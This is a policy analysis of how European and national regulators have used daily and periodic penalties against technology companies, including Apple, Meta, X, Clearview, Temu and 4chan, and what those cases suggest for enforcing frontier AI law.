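Speed matters especially in cases about training data because a company can't easily remove what a finished model has learned from people's posts. An order issued after training has ended may have to require the company to retrain or delete the model. That is much more expensive than stopping the collection of posts, and it gives the company a stronger argument for asking a court to suspend the order.

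### Clearview AI and firms out of reach

Clearview AI, a US company, copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites to build a search engine for faces. The police can use a picture of a stranger to find other pictures of the same person. The CNIL told Clearview to stop collecting photographs of people in France and to delete those it had. Clearview did not respond within the two months the CNIL allowed.

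In October 2022 the CNIL fined Clearview €20 million and repeated the order, this time giving the company two months to comply before it would owe €100,000 a day. IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI* confirms the daily rate. Clearview sent no proof that it had complied, so in April 2023 the CNIL set a penalty of €5.2 million, equal to 52 days at the full rate, as EDPB's *Facial recognition* records.

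None of these steps seems to have worked. Clearview denied that French regulators had any authority over it, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview denies jurisdiction of French regulator in response to €20M fine*. CPO Magazine's *Overdue Data Protection Fine for Clearview AI Facial Recognition Software* reported that Clearview had not paid the original fine.

Dutch regulators also fined Clearview €30.5 million in September 2024, with further penalties of up to €5.1 million if the breaches continued. Clearview called the decision unlawful and unenforceable, saying it had no office or customers in the EU.

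Clearview had no property in France for the CNIL to seize, and US courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' fines. A company in that position can ignore a daily penalty of any size because it will almost certainly never have to pay.

Regulators can instead put pressure on people and organisations they can reach. The Dutch regulator said it was looking into whether Clearview's directors could be personally liable, which would matter to any director who wanted to travel to Europe or do business there. In 2021 Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police for using Clearview's software. The fine made the software riskier to use in Europe, though it did not make Clearview delete any photographs.

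The leading American AI developers are much easier to reach because they have European offices and many paying customers. A regulator could threaten their sales even if it struggled to collect a penalty. The harder case is a developer abroad that earns nothing in Europe and publishes its model weights for anyone to download. The AI Act requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, which gives the Commission a contact, but the representative need not hold any of the developer's money. Withdrawing the model would do little once people had copied it. The Commission would have to turn to the websites that host the model and the European businesses that build products on it.

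## What has the threat of periodic penalties done under the DMA and DSA?

As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have charged any company a periodic penalty under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) or the Digital Services Act (DSA). It has threatened several companies with one, and they usually changed something by the deadline, but the changes seldom ended the dispute. Apple replaced its first set of new terms 15 months later, Meta made a further concession after five months, and X has until January 2027 to carry out its plan.

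### What the Commission can threaten

The DMA's gatekeepers run services that many other businesses depend on, such as app stores and social networks. The DSA puts its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Under both laws, the Commission can fine a company for a breach and order it to stop. The fine can reach 10% of worldwide annual turnover under the DMA (20% for a repeat offence) and 6% under the DSA. If the company disobeys the order, the Commission can add periodic penalties under Article 31 of the DMA or Article 76 of the DSA, with the usual daily limit of 5% of average daily turnover. At that rate, a periodic penalty would take 438 days to match the highest DSA fine.

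The Commission can use periodic penalties under the DSA to make a company:

- answer a formal demand for information;
- submit to an inspection;
- obey interim measures;
- keep commitments that the Commission has made binding;
- obey a non-compliance decision, including any action plan that follows from it.

The DMA's list is similar. It also covers access to a company's data and algorithms, and decisions that specify what a particular gatekeeper must do to comply. The Commission can therefore threaten a daily penalty to get documents or stop something dangerous long before it has proved a breach.

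For the duties that apply only to the largest platforms, the DSA adds a stage between the order and the fix, in which the company writes an action plan. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, has a month to give its opinion on the plan, and the Commission has another month to decide (RTTNews, *EU fines X 120 mln euros for breaching transparency obligations under DSA*). The Commission then sets a period for carrying out the plan. A company that keeps to this timetable owes no periodic penalty, even though the breach may continue throughout.

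### X and the blue checkmark

The Commission opened its case against X, Elon Musk's social network, on 18 December 2023. Almost two years later, on 5 December 2025, it adopted its first DSA non-compliance decision and fined the company €120 million. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists three breaches:

- X's blue checkmark had once shown that X had verified who was behind an account. X now sold it to subscribers, which misled users and exposed them to scams.
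- The public archive of adverts that X had to keep was unreliable and left out important information.
- X made it hard for researchers to study public posts, partly by banning them from collecting the posts automatically.

The Commission based the fine on the seriousness of the breaches, how long they had lasted and how many Europeans they affected. Outside estimates put X's annual revenue at around $2.5–3 billion, which would make the 6% cap roughly €130–155 million and put the fine close to the maximum. The fine would be a far smaller share of the cap if the Commission counted revenue from Musk's other companies, as it had reportedly considered doing. Using X's revenue alone, the highest possible periodic penalty would be only about €300,000–350,000 a day.

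X had 60 working days to say how it would fix the checkmark and 90 to submit an action plan on adverts and research. It also had to pay the fine or provide a financial guarantee while it appealed. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) cites media reports that X met the 60-day deadline. The Commission would not tell Alaphilippe, who runs a group that researches disinformation, whether X had paid or given a guarantee.

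X dealt with the checkmark by changing its label from "verified" to "premium". Samyn and Rossetti, of the consumer organisation BEUC, argued in *Renting credibility* (2026) that scammers could still exploit the confusion and that the greater danger was how X's algorithm treats accounts with a checkmark.

X went further in its action plan. It promised to improve the search function in its advert archive, provide more information about each advert, give researchers who qualify free access to public data, and stop banning those researchers from collecting posts automatically. On 15 June the Board judged the plan insufficient overall, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. The Commission still accepted it a month later, after clarifying some points that X had to take into account, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services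 Act* (2026).

X then had six months to make the changes, followed by an independent audit. The audit should finish around mid-January 2027, about 13 months after the fine and three years after the case began. A periodic penalty for failing to carry out the plan is therefore unlikely before 2027.

X appealed the decision in February 2026, and the appeal continued after the Commission approved X's plan, according to AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). Unlike an appeal in Ireland, a challenge in the EU courts does not automatically suspend the fine or the order, so X still had to offer a fix while it appealed.

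### Temu and AliExpress

The Commission fined two more platforms in 2026, both of them online marketplaces:

| Company | Fine | Breach | Action plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temu | €200 million, first half of 2026 | Poor assessment of the risk from illegal products | Due 28 August; accepted in October |
| AliExpress | €550 million, July 2026 | Poor assessment and reduction of that risk | Due 20 October |

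These cases matter for frontier AI because the DSA duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" closely resembles the duty that the AI Act places on the most capable models. Under both laws, a company studies the dangers of its own product and the regulator must judge whether it did so properly.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said when announcing the Temu decision that "risk assessments are not box-ticking exercises". According to *The Commission takes the lead*, a note by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, she complained that Temu had underestimated the risks and lacked solid evidence. The note also reports the Commission's warning that Temu could face periodic penalties if it did not comply.

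The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) describes the five measures in the plan that the Commission accepted on 26 October. Temu will analyse the risks of its own platform, use reliable metrics, look for weaknesses in its content moderation, and examine how its recommendations and sellers might spread illegal goods. It has four months to produce an interim assessment.

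These measures are mostly about understanding the problem. A daily penalty attached to the plan would press Temu to finish its analysis, but would not by itself remove a dangerous toy from the site. In November the Commission reached a separate preliminary finding that Temu had not done enough to reduce the risk (*Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). It will need another final decision before it can use a periodic penalty to enforce that part of the law.

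A regulator could run into the same problem with an AI developer. If it orders only a better assessment of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, the developer can comply by writing a good report without changing the model. The order would have to require both the assessment and suitable safeguards.

*AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reports that AliExpress assessed its moderation by a single measure that made it look better than it was. The company's own tests found that unsafe toys and dangerous cosmetics stayed online for weeks after someone flagged them, and its recommendation system promoted illegal products to shoppers.

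Corder (2026), in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*, reported for the Associated Press that the fine covered conduct up to at least June 2025, when the Commission issued its preliminary findings. The formal decision came 13 months later. Until then, the Commission had no non-compliance decision to back with a daily penalty, so the pressure to comply had to come mainly from the prospect of a fine. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it had already made significant improvements.

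Other cases have not reached that stage. In February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over addictive design, and on 3 December it did the same against Meta over scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk reports.

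### Companies that avoided a fine

In at least three DSA cases, the Commission accepted binding commitments instead of imposing a fine for the conduct they covered. It can enforce these commitments without proving the original breach.

The quickest case concerned TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of an important new feature before they launch it. TikTok launched the rewards in France and Spain in spring 2024 without giving the Commission an assessment. On 22 April the Commission opened a case, demanded the assessment under threat of fines and periodic penalties, and said it intended to suspend the rewards throughout the EU. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. In August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them for good.

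The threat of suspension probably mattered more than the threat of penalties, since TikTok could have escaped the penalties by handing over the document. But the case is the closest parallel under either law to the release of a model without its safety tests, and the Commission got the product off the market within days. It helped that TikTok Lite was new and that the rewards were a small part of TikTok's business. A developer would have much more to lose by withdrawing its main model.

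TikTok also avoided a fine over its advert archive. On the day the Commission fined X, it accepted TikTok's promise to fix similar faults within a year. X will finish its own repairs around January 2027 if it keeps to its plan. The fine may have punished X's breach and warned other companies, but it did not get users a working archive much sooner than the settlement with TikTok.

AliExpress made binding commitments in June 2025 on several other parts of its business, such as how it handles complaints and checks its traders. These commitments did not prevent a later fine for the illegal products.

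A current investigation could test how the DSA deals with an AI product that has already been released. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a case over X's use of the Grok chatbot, which had generated sexualised images of real people. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks before introducing the relevant functions. If X did not, any assessment the Commission orders now will come too late to prevent the images that people have already shared.

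### Apple's new terms, twice

On 23 April 2025 the Commission adopted its first two DMA non-compliance decisions. It fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from freely telling users about cheaper offers outside the App Store, and Meta €200 million over its advertising. Each company had 60 days to comply or risk a periodic penalty.

Each fine was a little over 0.1% of the company's 2024 turnover. A periodic penalty could have cost far more. At the maximum rate, Apple would have owed about $54 million a day, and the total would have exceeded its fine in about 11 days.

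Apple announced new terms on 26 June 2025, the day its deadline ran out. The terms made it much easier for developers to send users to outside offers, but added new charges on what those users bought: an initial acquisition fee, a store services fee and a 5% technology commission. Together these could reach 20% of a sale. Apple also challenged the Commission's decision in court.

The Commission asked developers what they thought of the new terms and kept talking to Apple, but did not start a periodic penalty. In August 2026, Apple (2026) announced it would replace the terms from 1 October. It dropped the acquisition and services fees and set a 15% commission on purchases that users make through a link (10% for small developers and some others). It also dropped an older charge for each installation of a popular app, which had discouraged developers from using rival app stores.

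Apple said the new terms resolved its disagreements with the Commission over business terms and alternative distribution. Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) reported that the Commission welcomed the new terms but promised only to monitor how Apple applied them. The head of Aptoide, a rival app store, thought removing the installation fee could make competition fairer.

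Xinhua also noted that each time Apple has opened up in response to the DMA since 2024, it has added new terms that helped it keep its position. When it first allowed rival app stores in Europe, for instance, it introduced the installation fee that it has now abandoned. Even under the latest terms, developers must keep the payment options they choose for 12 months, and Apple still reviews every app that people install from outside its store.

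Apple paid no periodic penalties while it waited, and it collected the 2025 fees for more than a year. Nobody outside the company can say whether waiting was profitable, because outsiders don't know how much Apple earned from those fees.

### Meta's missed deadline

The Commission's case against Meta concerned the consent-or-pay choice that the company introduced in November 2023. The DMA requires gatekeepers to give people who refuse consent an equivalent service that uses less of their data, and the Commission decided that a paid version did not meet this requirement. In November 2024 Meta added a free version with less personalised adverts, so the €200 million fine covered only the period from March 2024 until then. The Commission continued to examine whether the newer version complied.

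Meta made further changes around its deadline in June 2025. The Commission described them as limited and could not confirm that they were enough to comply. It warned Meta that a periodic penalty could run from 27 June if the breach continued.

The Commission imposed no penalty that summer or autumn. On 8 December it announced that Meta had agreed to give users a new choice from January 2026 between fully personalised adverts and adverts based on less data. The Commission planned to gather evidence on how the choice worked. It does not appear to have since ruled on whether Meta complies, or to have penalised the company for the intervening months.

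At the maximum rate of about $22.5 million a day, Meta would have owed $3.7 billion for the 164 days between the deadline and the agreement. Even a tenth of that would have been well above its fine.

The threat may still have influenced Meta. The Commission had named 27 June as the date from which penalties might run, so Meta did not know whether it would have to pay for the days it spent negotiating after that. Microsoft had faced the same kind of uncertainty, but the Commission did make it pay for the delay.

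### Pressure from Washington

The US government objected to both sets of decisions. The White House called the fines on Apple and Meta a "novel form of economic extortion". In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Commission had delayed its decision on X while the EU and the US negotiated on trade. When the decision came, President Donald Trump called the fine censorship. A few weeks later the State Department imposed sanctions on five people, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA.

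In September 2026 the US said it would join X's court challenge to its €120 million EU fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The EU replied that it would keep pursuing the fine (France24, *The EU vows to pursue a €120 million fine on X*, 2026).

Alaphilippe thinks the pressure has made the Commission timid. It announced the X fine in a press release on a Friday afternoon, with no speech from its president, and did not publish the decision. The US House of Representatives published it in January 2026, as part of its campaign against European rules. When Alaphilippe's organisation asked for the text, the Commission answered that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate.

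The Chinese owners of Temu and AliExpress are much bigger businesses than X, so the larger fines on those marketplaces are to be expected and are not strong evidence that the Commission is harder on Chinese-owned companies. The Commission also fined all three American companies despite the objections. Political pressure may explain the delay in the X case better than it explains the size of the fines.

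Pressure from the US government could affect periodic penalties more than fines. A daily penalty keeps pushing a company to comply only if the Commission is willing to let the amount grow for months, whatever the company's government does in the meantime. A developer that expects Washington to force a settlement will give little weight to each day's penalty, even if the rate is high.

### Does a threat work if nobody carries it out?

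One reading of this record is that the threat works, and that the Commission has imposed no periodic penalties because it has not needed to. Apple acted on the last day allowed, X offered its changes on time, and Temu submitted a plan that the Commission accepted. The companies might have done much less without the threat of penalties that grew with each day of delay.

Alternatively, companies may have learned to offer the smallest change that will reopen negotiations. Apple replaced a restriction with a set of fees. Meta offered changes that the Commission considered limited, and five more months passed. Each offer gave the Commission something new to assess, and it imposed no periodic penalties during the assessment. In its first review of the DMA, published in April 2026, the Commission complained that some gatekeepers were evading their duties or creating technical obstacles, according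 to a Chinese-language Xinhua report (Zhang and Zhang, 2026).

For the DMA, this less flattering account fits the evidence better. Like Google, both companies made changes by the deadline but decided for themselves how far to go. If the threat of periodic penalties had been enough to make them comply, the Commission would not have needed a second round of concessions.

As in the French cookie case, the threat seems to have worked better where the regulator wanted something specific. TikTok could suspend its rewards, and X could submit a plan. Apple had to give developers fair access and Meta had to offer an equivalent service, standards that left plenty of room for argument. With only a handful of cases, though, the pattern could also reflect how much money each company stood to lose.

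The Commission had a reasonable excuse for waiting. Charging Meta a periodic penalty would have required a second decision and probably led to a court case. A settlement gave users a new choice in January 2026, probably years before a court would have finished reviewing the penalty, so waiting may have been the quickest option for the users of this one service.

Once a regulator does not charge a company for the days between an inadequate first offer and a better one, the next company will expect the same treatment. It can make a weak offer at the deadline, wait for the regulator's objections, and improve the offer when the threat of penalties becomes serious. A higher daily rate can counter this only if companies believe the regulator will charge it.

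The Commission could limit this problem and still negotiate by starting the penalty at the deadline, keeping it running while it assesses an offer, and cancelling the penalty for the days since the offer arrived if the offer is adequate. A company with an adequate fix would then pay nothing for the time the Commission took to assess it, while one that made a token change would pay for the time it gained. Firmer penalties have already been tried outside the Commission's own cases, including in a Dutch court order against Meta under the DSA.

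## What happens when the daily penalty starts within days or weeks?

National courts and regulators have attached daily or weekly penalties to short deadlines, in one case only five working days. Companies seldom met the deadlines. Meta changed Facebook and Instagram for most Dutch users about three months after a court gave it two weeks to do so. Apple let a weekly penalty reach its €50 million cap before it gave Dutch dating apps a proper choice of payment system. The web forum 4chan ignored a daily penalty in Britain until it ran out.

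| Case | Deadline | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple: payments in Dutch dating apps | Two months from August 2021; penalties began in January 2022 | €5 million a week, up to €50 million | Apple reached the cap in March 2022; the regulator accepted its changes in June |
| Meta: feeds without profiling in the Netherlands | Two weeks from 2 October 2025, later extended to 31 December | €100,000 a day, up to €5 million (later €10 million) | Most users had the change by 6 January 2026, the rest after mid-March |
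| Meta: AI training in Brazil | Five working days in July 2024, later extended | 50,000 reais (about $8,800) a day | The regulator lifted its ban on 30 August 2024 in return for a compliance plan |
| xAI and X: sexualised images made by Grok | None; in force from 26 March 2026 | €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, for each of three companies | Unclear |
| 4chan: age checks in the UK | 2 April 2026 | £500 a day until 1 June at the latest | 4chan refused to pay |

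### Apple and the Dutch dating apps

In August 2021 the Dutch competition authority, ACM, ordered Apple to let dating apps in the Netherlands use other payment systems and tell users about ways to pay outside the app. Apple had two months to change its terms, or it would owe a penalty for every week of delay. Apple went to court, and on 24 December a judge suspended part of the order and limited the penalty to €5 million a week and €50 million in total, according to a later ACM decision.

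The penalty began in January 2022, and Apple responded with partial changes. At first, developers could only express an "interest" in using another payment system. Apple also seemed to make them choose between an alternative system inside the app and a link to one outside it, although ACM had required both. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Fines in Dutch Antitrust Case Hit 50 Million Euros* (2022), Apple then allowed outside payments, but only in a separate version of the app that could not offer Apple's own system. In February ACM called the separate app unnecessary and unreasonable. ACM kept charging Apple while it assessed these offers, something the Commission did not do with Meta in 2025.

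Apple's worldwide sales averaged about $1 billion a day, so the full €50 million was little more than an hour's revenue. Dutch dating apps were also a tiny market for Apple, but it probably cared more about the precedent, because a full concession would have given other regulators and developers of other kinds of app an example to cite.

ACM accepted Apple's changes in June 2022 and said its penalty had forced Apple to make them, in a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Paid the Netherlands €50 Million as It Dragged Its Feet*. The timing only partly supports this. Apple sent an adjusted proposal in late March, just as the tenth payment fell due, but ACM did not accept its terms until eleven weeks after the penalty had stopped growing. During those weeks, Apple could not save any money under the order by complying sooner. The prospect of a second order with a higher rate probably influenced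 Apple more than the €50 million it already owed.

Dating apps could now take payments in other ways, but parts of the dispute are still open. In June 2025, the District Court of Rotterdam upheld both the finding that Apple abused its position and the €50 million penalty, according to Bird & Bird's *A swipe at Apple's power*. Apple has appealed again. ACM has postponed enforcing a remaining part of the order, and in July 2025 it put off giving a view on Apple's commission while Apple was talking to the European Commission.

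### Meta and the Dutch feeds

The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, such as one that shows friends' posts in order of date instead of choosing posts based on what the platform knows about the user. Facebook and Instagram had such a feed, but it was hard to find, and the apps went back to the profiled one whenever a user closed them or moved to another section.

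Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025, a few weeks before a general election. On 2 October, a court in Amsterdam gave Meta two weeks to make the apps remember a user's choice and to make the option easy to reach on certain named screens. Otherwise, Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The group had asked for €250,000 a day, up to €100 million, according to PYMNTS.

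Meta first told the court that the changes would take at least six to twelve months (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). By the end of October, it had cut its estimate to less than four months, saying that it was already building the changes and would finish by 31 January 2026 at the latest. The short deadline seems to have led Meta to give a more realistic estimate.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) still gave Meta more time. The changes affected core parts of both apps, Meta had to test them for privacy and security, and Apple and Google had to approve the new versions. Bits of Freedom suggested a quicker temporary fix, but the judges expected it to save little time and carry much greater risks. On 28 October they suspended the order until 31 December. The Dutch election that had made the case most urgent was held the next day, with the old design still in use.

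Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, 96 days after the first ruling. About 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March because Meta was still dealing with bugs. (Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* (2026) dates the new option to 1 January, a difference worth about half a million euros at €100,000 a day.)

The penalty applied to any failure to comply fully. If the missing 4% counted as a failure, Meta would have reached the €5 million cap on 19 February, weeks before those users got the feature. On 10 March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) raised the cap to €10 million, largely because Meta could reach the old one so soon. The court saw too little reason to raise it to €100 million, and it did not change the daily rate because nobody had challenged it.

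Bits of Freedom had to work out for itself whether Meta had complied. Its *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) describes months of testing in which different people saw different screens. The testers often couldn't tell whether they were looking at a bug, one of Meta's routine experiments or a group of users Meta had left out. By August, Bits of Freedom thought Meta was obeying the whole order. The two sides were still discussing whether it had done so on time, so Meta may still owe penalties.

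The daily rate was about 0.02% of Meta's average daily revenue, about the same as in Norway, where Meta kept using people's data while the penalty accrued. But the Dutch order required far less. The tailored feed could remain the default, so Meta stood to lose only the attention of users who chose to switch, and only in one country. People elsewhere in the EU still have the old version, according to Fabbri. Meta dropped its objections to the substance of the ruling a day before the appeal hearing, though it has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

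### Brazil's ban on AI training

On 2 July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training AI on personal data from its platforms. The order was a preventive measure, which the ANPD can impose before it finishes investigating (Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* covers all three rounds of the case). Meta had five working days to show that it had complied and would owe 50,000 reais for each day after that, the Associated Press (2024) reported.

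Human Rights Watch (2024) highlighted two reasons for the decision. AI systems that use children's data can expose those children to harm and exploitation. People who shared things online years before these systems existed also could not have expected a company to use what they shared in this way.

Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. The regulator refused on 10 July but gave the company more time to prove that it had complied, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Upheld preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. The ANPD lifted the ban on 30 August, 59 days after imposing it, when it approved a compliance plan. Meta promised to notify Facebook and Instagram users about the training, describe it more precisely in its privacy notice and tell people they had a right to object, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced suspension of preventive measures and approval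 of compliance plan*.

A full year of the daily fine would have come to about $3.2 million, which Meta takes in roughly every ten minutes. The ban put much more pressure on the company, because it couldn't lawfully use the data until the regulator was satisfied. A month earlier, Meta had paused similar plans in the EU and the UK after objections from 11 regulators, without facing a daily fine.

Ronaldo Lemos, of a think tank in Rio de Janeiro, told the Associated Press that the ANPD had punished Meta for being the only big technology company to announce its plans clearly and in advance. He thought the decision would encourage other companies to be less open. Frontier AI law faces the same difficulty, since regulators will learn of many breaches from what developers publish. If a regulator acts within days on what a developer discloses, the penalty for concealing it needs to be heavier.

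### Grok and the order with no grace period

On 29 December 2025 Elon Musk announced that X users could edit images on the platform with Grok, which his company xAI develops. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images over the following eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. On 9 January the companies limited the feature to paying users, and they added more safeguards later that month.

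Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that combats online sexual abuse, went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026). It applied on 19 February and received a judgment 35 days later.

The Amsterdam District Court (2026) banned xAI from making or distributing images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, and from producing or offering child sexual abuse material there. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok is in breach. The order applied immediately. Each of the three defendants (xAI, X Corp. and X's Irish company) owes €100,000 for every day it disobeys, up to €10 million.

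The companies said that they shared Offlimits' aims and had already taken effective measures, but that nobody could guarantee perfect compliance. On 9 March Offlimits could still use Grok to make a sexualised video from a photograph of a real man, and Grok did not check whether he had consented. The judge gave the companies' categorical denials as a reason for attaching a penalty, and added that they would owe nothing if their safeguards worked as well as they claimed.

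The companies' technical argument has some force. The penalty is the same for a day with one forbidden image as for a day with ten thousand. If xAI blocked 99% of such images, it could still owe the full €100,000, so the penalty gives it little reason to make partial improvements. xAI could most reliably avoid the penalty by stopping Grok from editing photographs of real people altogether, which is much simpler than recognising every attempt at misuse.

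It is unclear whether the companies have obeyed the order or paid anything under it. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that Wired had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. The same week, Canada's privacy regulator said that the companies' remedies had fallen short, according to Xu's *Grok faces ongoing privacy scrutiny in Canada following findings of violation* (2026).

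Neither finding concerns people in the Netherlands, so neither proves a breach of the Dutch order. If the companies disobeyed it every day from the start, each would have reached its cap in early July, and together they would owe €30 million. Clubic reported that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million when it filed for a stock market listing.

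### 4chan and £500 a day

Britain's Online Safety Act requires sites that carry pornography to check that their visitors are adults. On 19 March 2026 the media regulator, Ofcom, fined 4chan, an American forum, £450,000 for having no such checks. It ordered 4chan to introduce them by 2 April or pay £500 a day until it complied or until 1 June, whichever came first, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users*. The daily penalty could therefore add at most £30,000, a fifteenth of the fine.

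In response to an information request, Ofcom confirmed that an earlier daily penalty against 4chan had run for its full sixty days and reached its maximum of £6,000, or £100 a day.

The March decisions also included a £50,000 fine for failing to assess the risk of illegal content, a duty much like the risk assessments that AI law requires. 4chan refused to pay any of the fines, according to Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines*. The low daily rates may reflect 4chan's small size, but a higher rate would hardly have helped, because 4chan denies that a British regulator has any authority over it and Ofcom has no obvious way to collect.

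### What made the difference?

Apple, Meta and 4chan could all have waited for their penalties to run out. If they had disobeyed continuously, Meta would have reached its original cap in 50 days, 4chan its second cap in 60 and Apple its cap in 70. Doubling Meta's cap added only another 50 days. The €100 million cap that Bits of Freedom wanted would have lasted nearly three years at the same daily rate. A court worried about an excessive total could schedule a review after a few months and let the penalty run until then.

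A company's size is a poor predictor of whether a daily rate will work. Every rate against Apple and Meta was trivial next to their revenue. Meta, which was giving up little, still offered Dutch users their new option within about three months, while Apple held out to protect a rule that it applied to apps around the world.

When a company gains a lot from a breach, an order to stop the activity can put more pressure on it than any daily penalty a court is likely to set. The Firewall, a Dutch campaign group that is suing Meta, is asking for a ban for this reason. Its article *Voor Meta zijn miljoenenboetes een vaste kostenpost* argues that Meta treats fines as a budgeted cost, and notes that Meta's shares beat the market on the day of its €1.2 billion privacy fine. But the article also reports larger sums that are harder to treat as routine: Meta settled with 29 US states for $17 billion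 in the summer of 2026 and later raised its spending forecast for the year by $10 billion to allow for legal costs.

The wording of the order also mattered. The Dutch court told Meta which screens had to carry the new option and when the apps had to remember it, which left little to negotiate. ACM told Apple what developers must be able to do, and Apple spent months proposing methods that were too awkward to be useful. In the Grok case, the court specified which images it was banning but left xAI to decide which safeguards would be enough.

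4chan knew exactly what Ofcom wanted, but the clear wording made no difference. Most of the large pornography sites faced the same duty and complied. Nearly 80% of the top 100 in the UK now have age checks, according to SCL's *Ofcom fines 4chan £450,000 for not protecting children* (2026). Many of them earn money from British visitors, and the Act lets Ofcom ask a court to cut a site off from its payment services, advertisers or visitors. Those powers are more useful than a higher daily rate against a company with no assets in the country, as with Clearview AI in France.

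## Is there measured evidence that escalation speeds up compliance?

There is some evidence, but none of it comes from large technology companies. No study appears to have measured whether a daily penalty makes a firm comply sooner than a one-off fine. The best evidence comes from American factories, which do more to fix pollution problems when fines rise for serious or repeated violations. An experiment with parents found that a small fine made their behaviour worse. The record among EU member states is mixed, and Hungary has let a penalty of €1 million a day run for more than two years.

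### Why the technology cases cannot settle it

There are too few technology cases to average out the differences between them. Meta changed its Dutch feeds much faster than Apple changed its Dutch payment rules, but the orders, the daily rates and the money at stake all differed. Comparing the two cases can suggest which of these differences mattered, but it can't test whether they did.

Regulators also choose which companies to threaten with daily penalties. The penalties will look less effective than they are if regulators pick companies that have already resisted for years, and more effective if they use the threat only for orders that are easy to obey.

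Regulators often use fines, orders and threats together. Google faced all three when it added a button for refusing cookies in France, and nobody knows what it would have done if one had been missing.

Counts of penalties charged leave out the most successful threats, because companies that comply by the deadline are never charged. Suppose a regulator threatens twenty companies with a daily penalty. Sixteen comply by the deadline, and one of the other four complies after paying for a few months. Counting only the penalties charged gives a success rate of one in four, although seventeen of the twenty companies complied. Some of those seventeen would have complied without the threat, so it can't be credited with all of them.

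A better test would compare similar offenders under different penalties, or the same offenders before and after a change in the rules. Studies of factories, drivers and parents have come closer to this.

### American factories

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) studies how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces air-pollution law. A plant with minor violations is a regular violator. If its violations are serious or repeated, the EPA can make it a "high priority violator", which brings more inspections, higher fines and explicit deadlines. The plant keeps that status until it has resolved every outstanding violation.

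This is escalation for repeated breach, but it also resembles a periodic penalty because the extra pressure lasts until the plant has fixed its violations. One Texas oil refinery became a high priority violator after a leak in 2011. When it had another small release the next year, regulators doubled the fine because of that status. The refinery came off the high priority list in 2013, after investing twice in pollution controls.

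The data cover 107,705 plants in the seven most polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. In an average quarter, regulators inspected about 8% of complying plants, 23% of regular violators and 40% of high priority violators. Average fines for the three groups were $40, $610 and $8,050. Regular violators invested in pollution controls in 4.9% of quarters, and high priority violators in 17.5%. That difference alone doesn't show that escalation works, because plants with worse problems also have more to fix.

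Blundell and her colleagues therefore built a model in which each violating plant decides every quarter whether to invest. Investing costs money and sometimes fails, but it improves the plant's chance of avoiding future fines and inspections. The researchers used real plants' choices to estimate how burdensome plants find investments, fines and high priority status. They then calculated what the same plants would do under other rules.

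If the EPA fined all violators equally and still collected the same total, they found, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To keep the damage at its current level with equal fines, it would have to collect 519% more. The table gives detailed results from a 2019 version of the study, in which Blundell and colleagues put the two increases at 167% and 533%:

| Fines in the model | Plants complying | Pollution damage per plant, per quarter | Fines per plant, per quarter |
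|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 94.4% | $1.51 million | $300 |
| Equal for all violators, same total | 66.6% | $3.97 million | $300 |
| Equal for all violators, same pollution | 93.7% | $1.51 million | $1,900 |
| Doubled for high priority violators | 94.7% | $1.47 million | $350 |
| Equal to the extra damage a violator causes | 95.9% | $1.31 million | $54,760 |

Escalation helps in the model mainly because some plants can fix their problems much more cheaply than others. A modest flat fine gets only the plants with cheap fixes to comply, but a rising fine can eventually get the rest to as well.

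Pollution increases so much under equal fines partly because the average fine also gets smaller. Many more plants stay out of compliance, so the same total in fines is spread over far more violators, and the average per violating plant falls from roughly $6,000 a quarter to about $900. A flat fine of around $35,000 would keep pollution at its current level, and fines equal to the damage would reduce it further.

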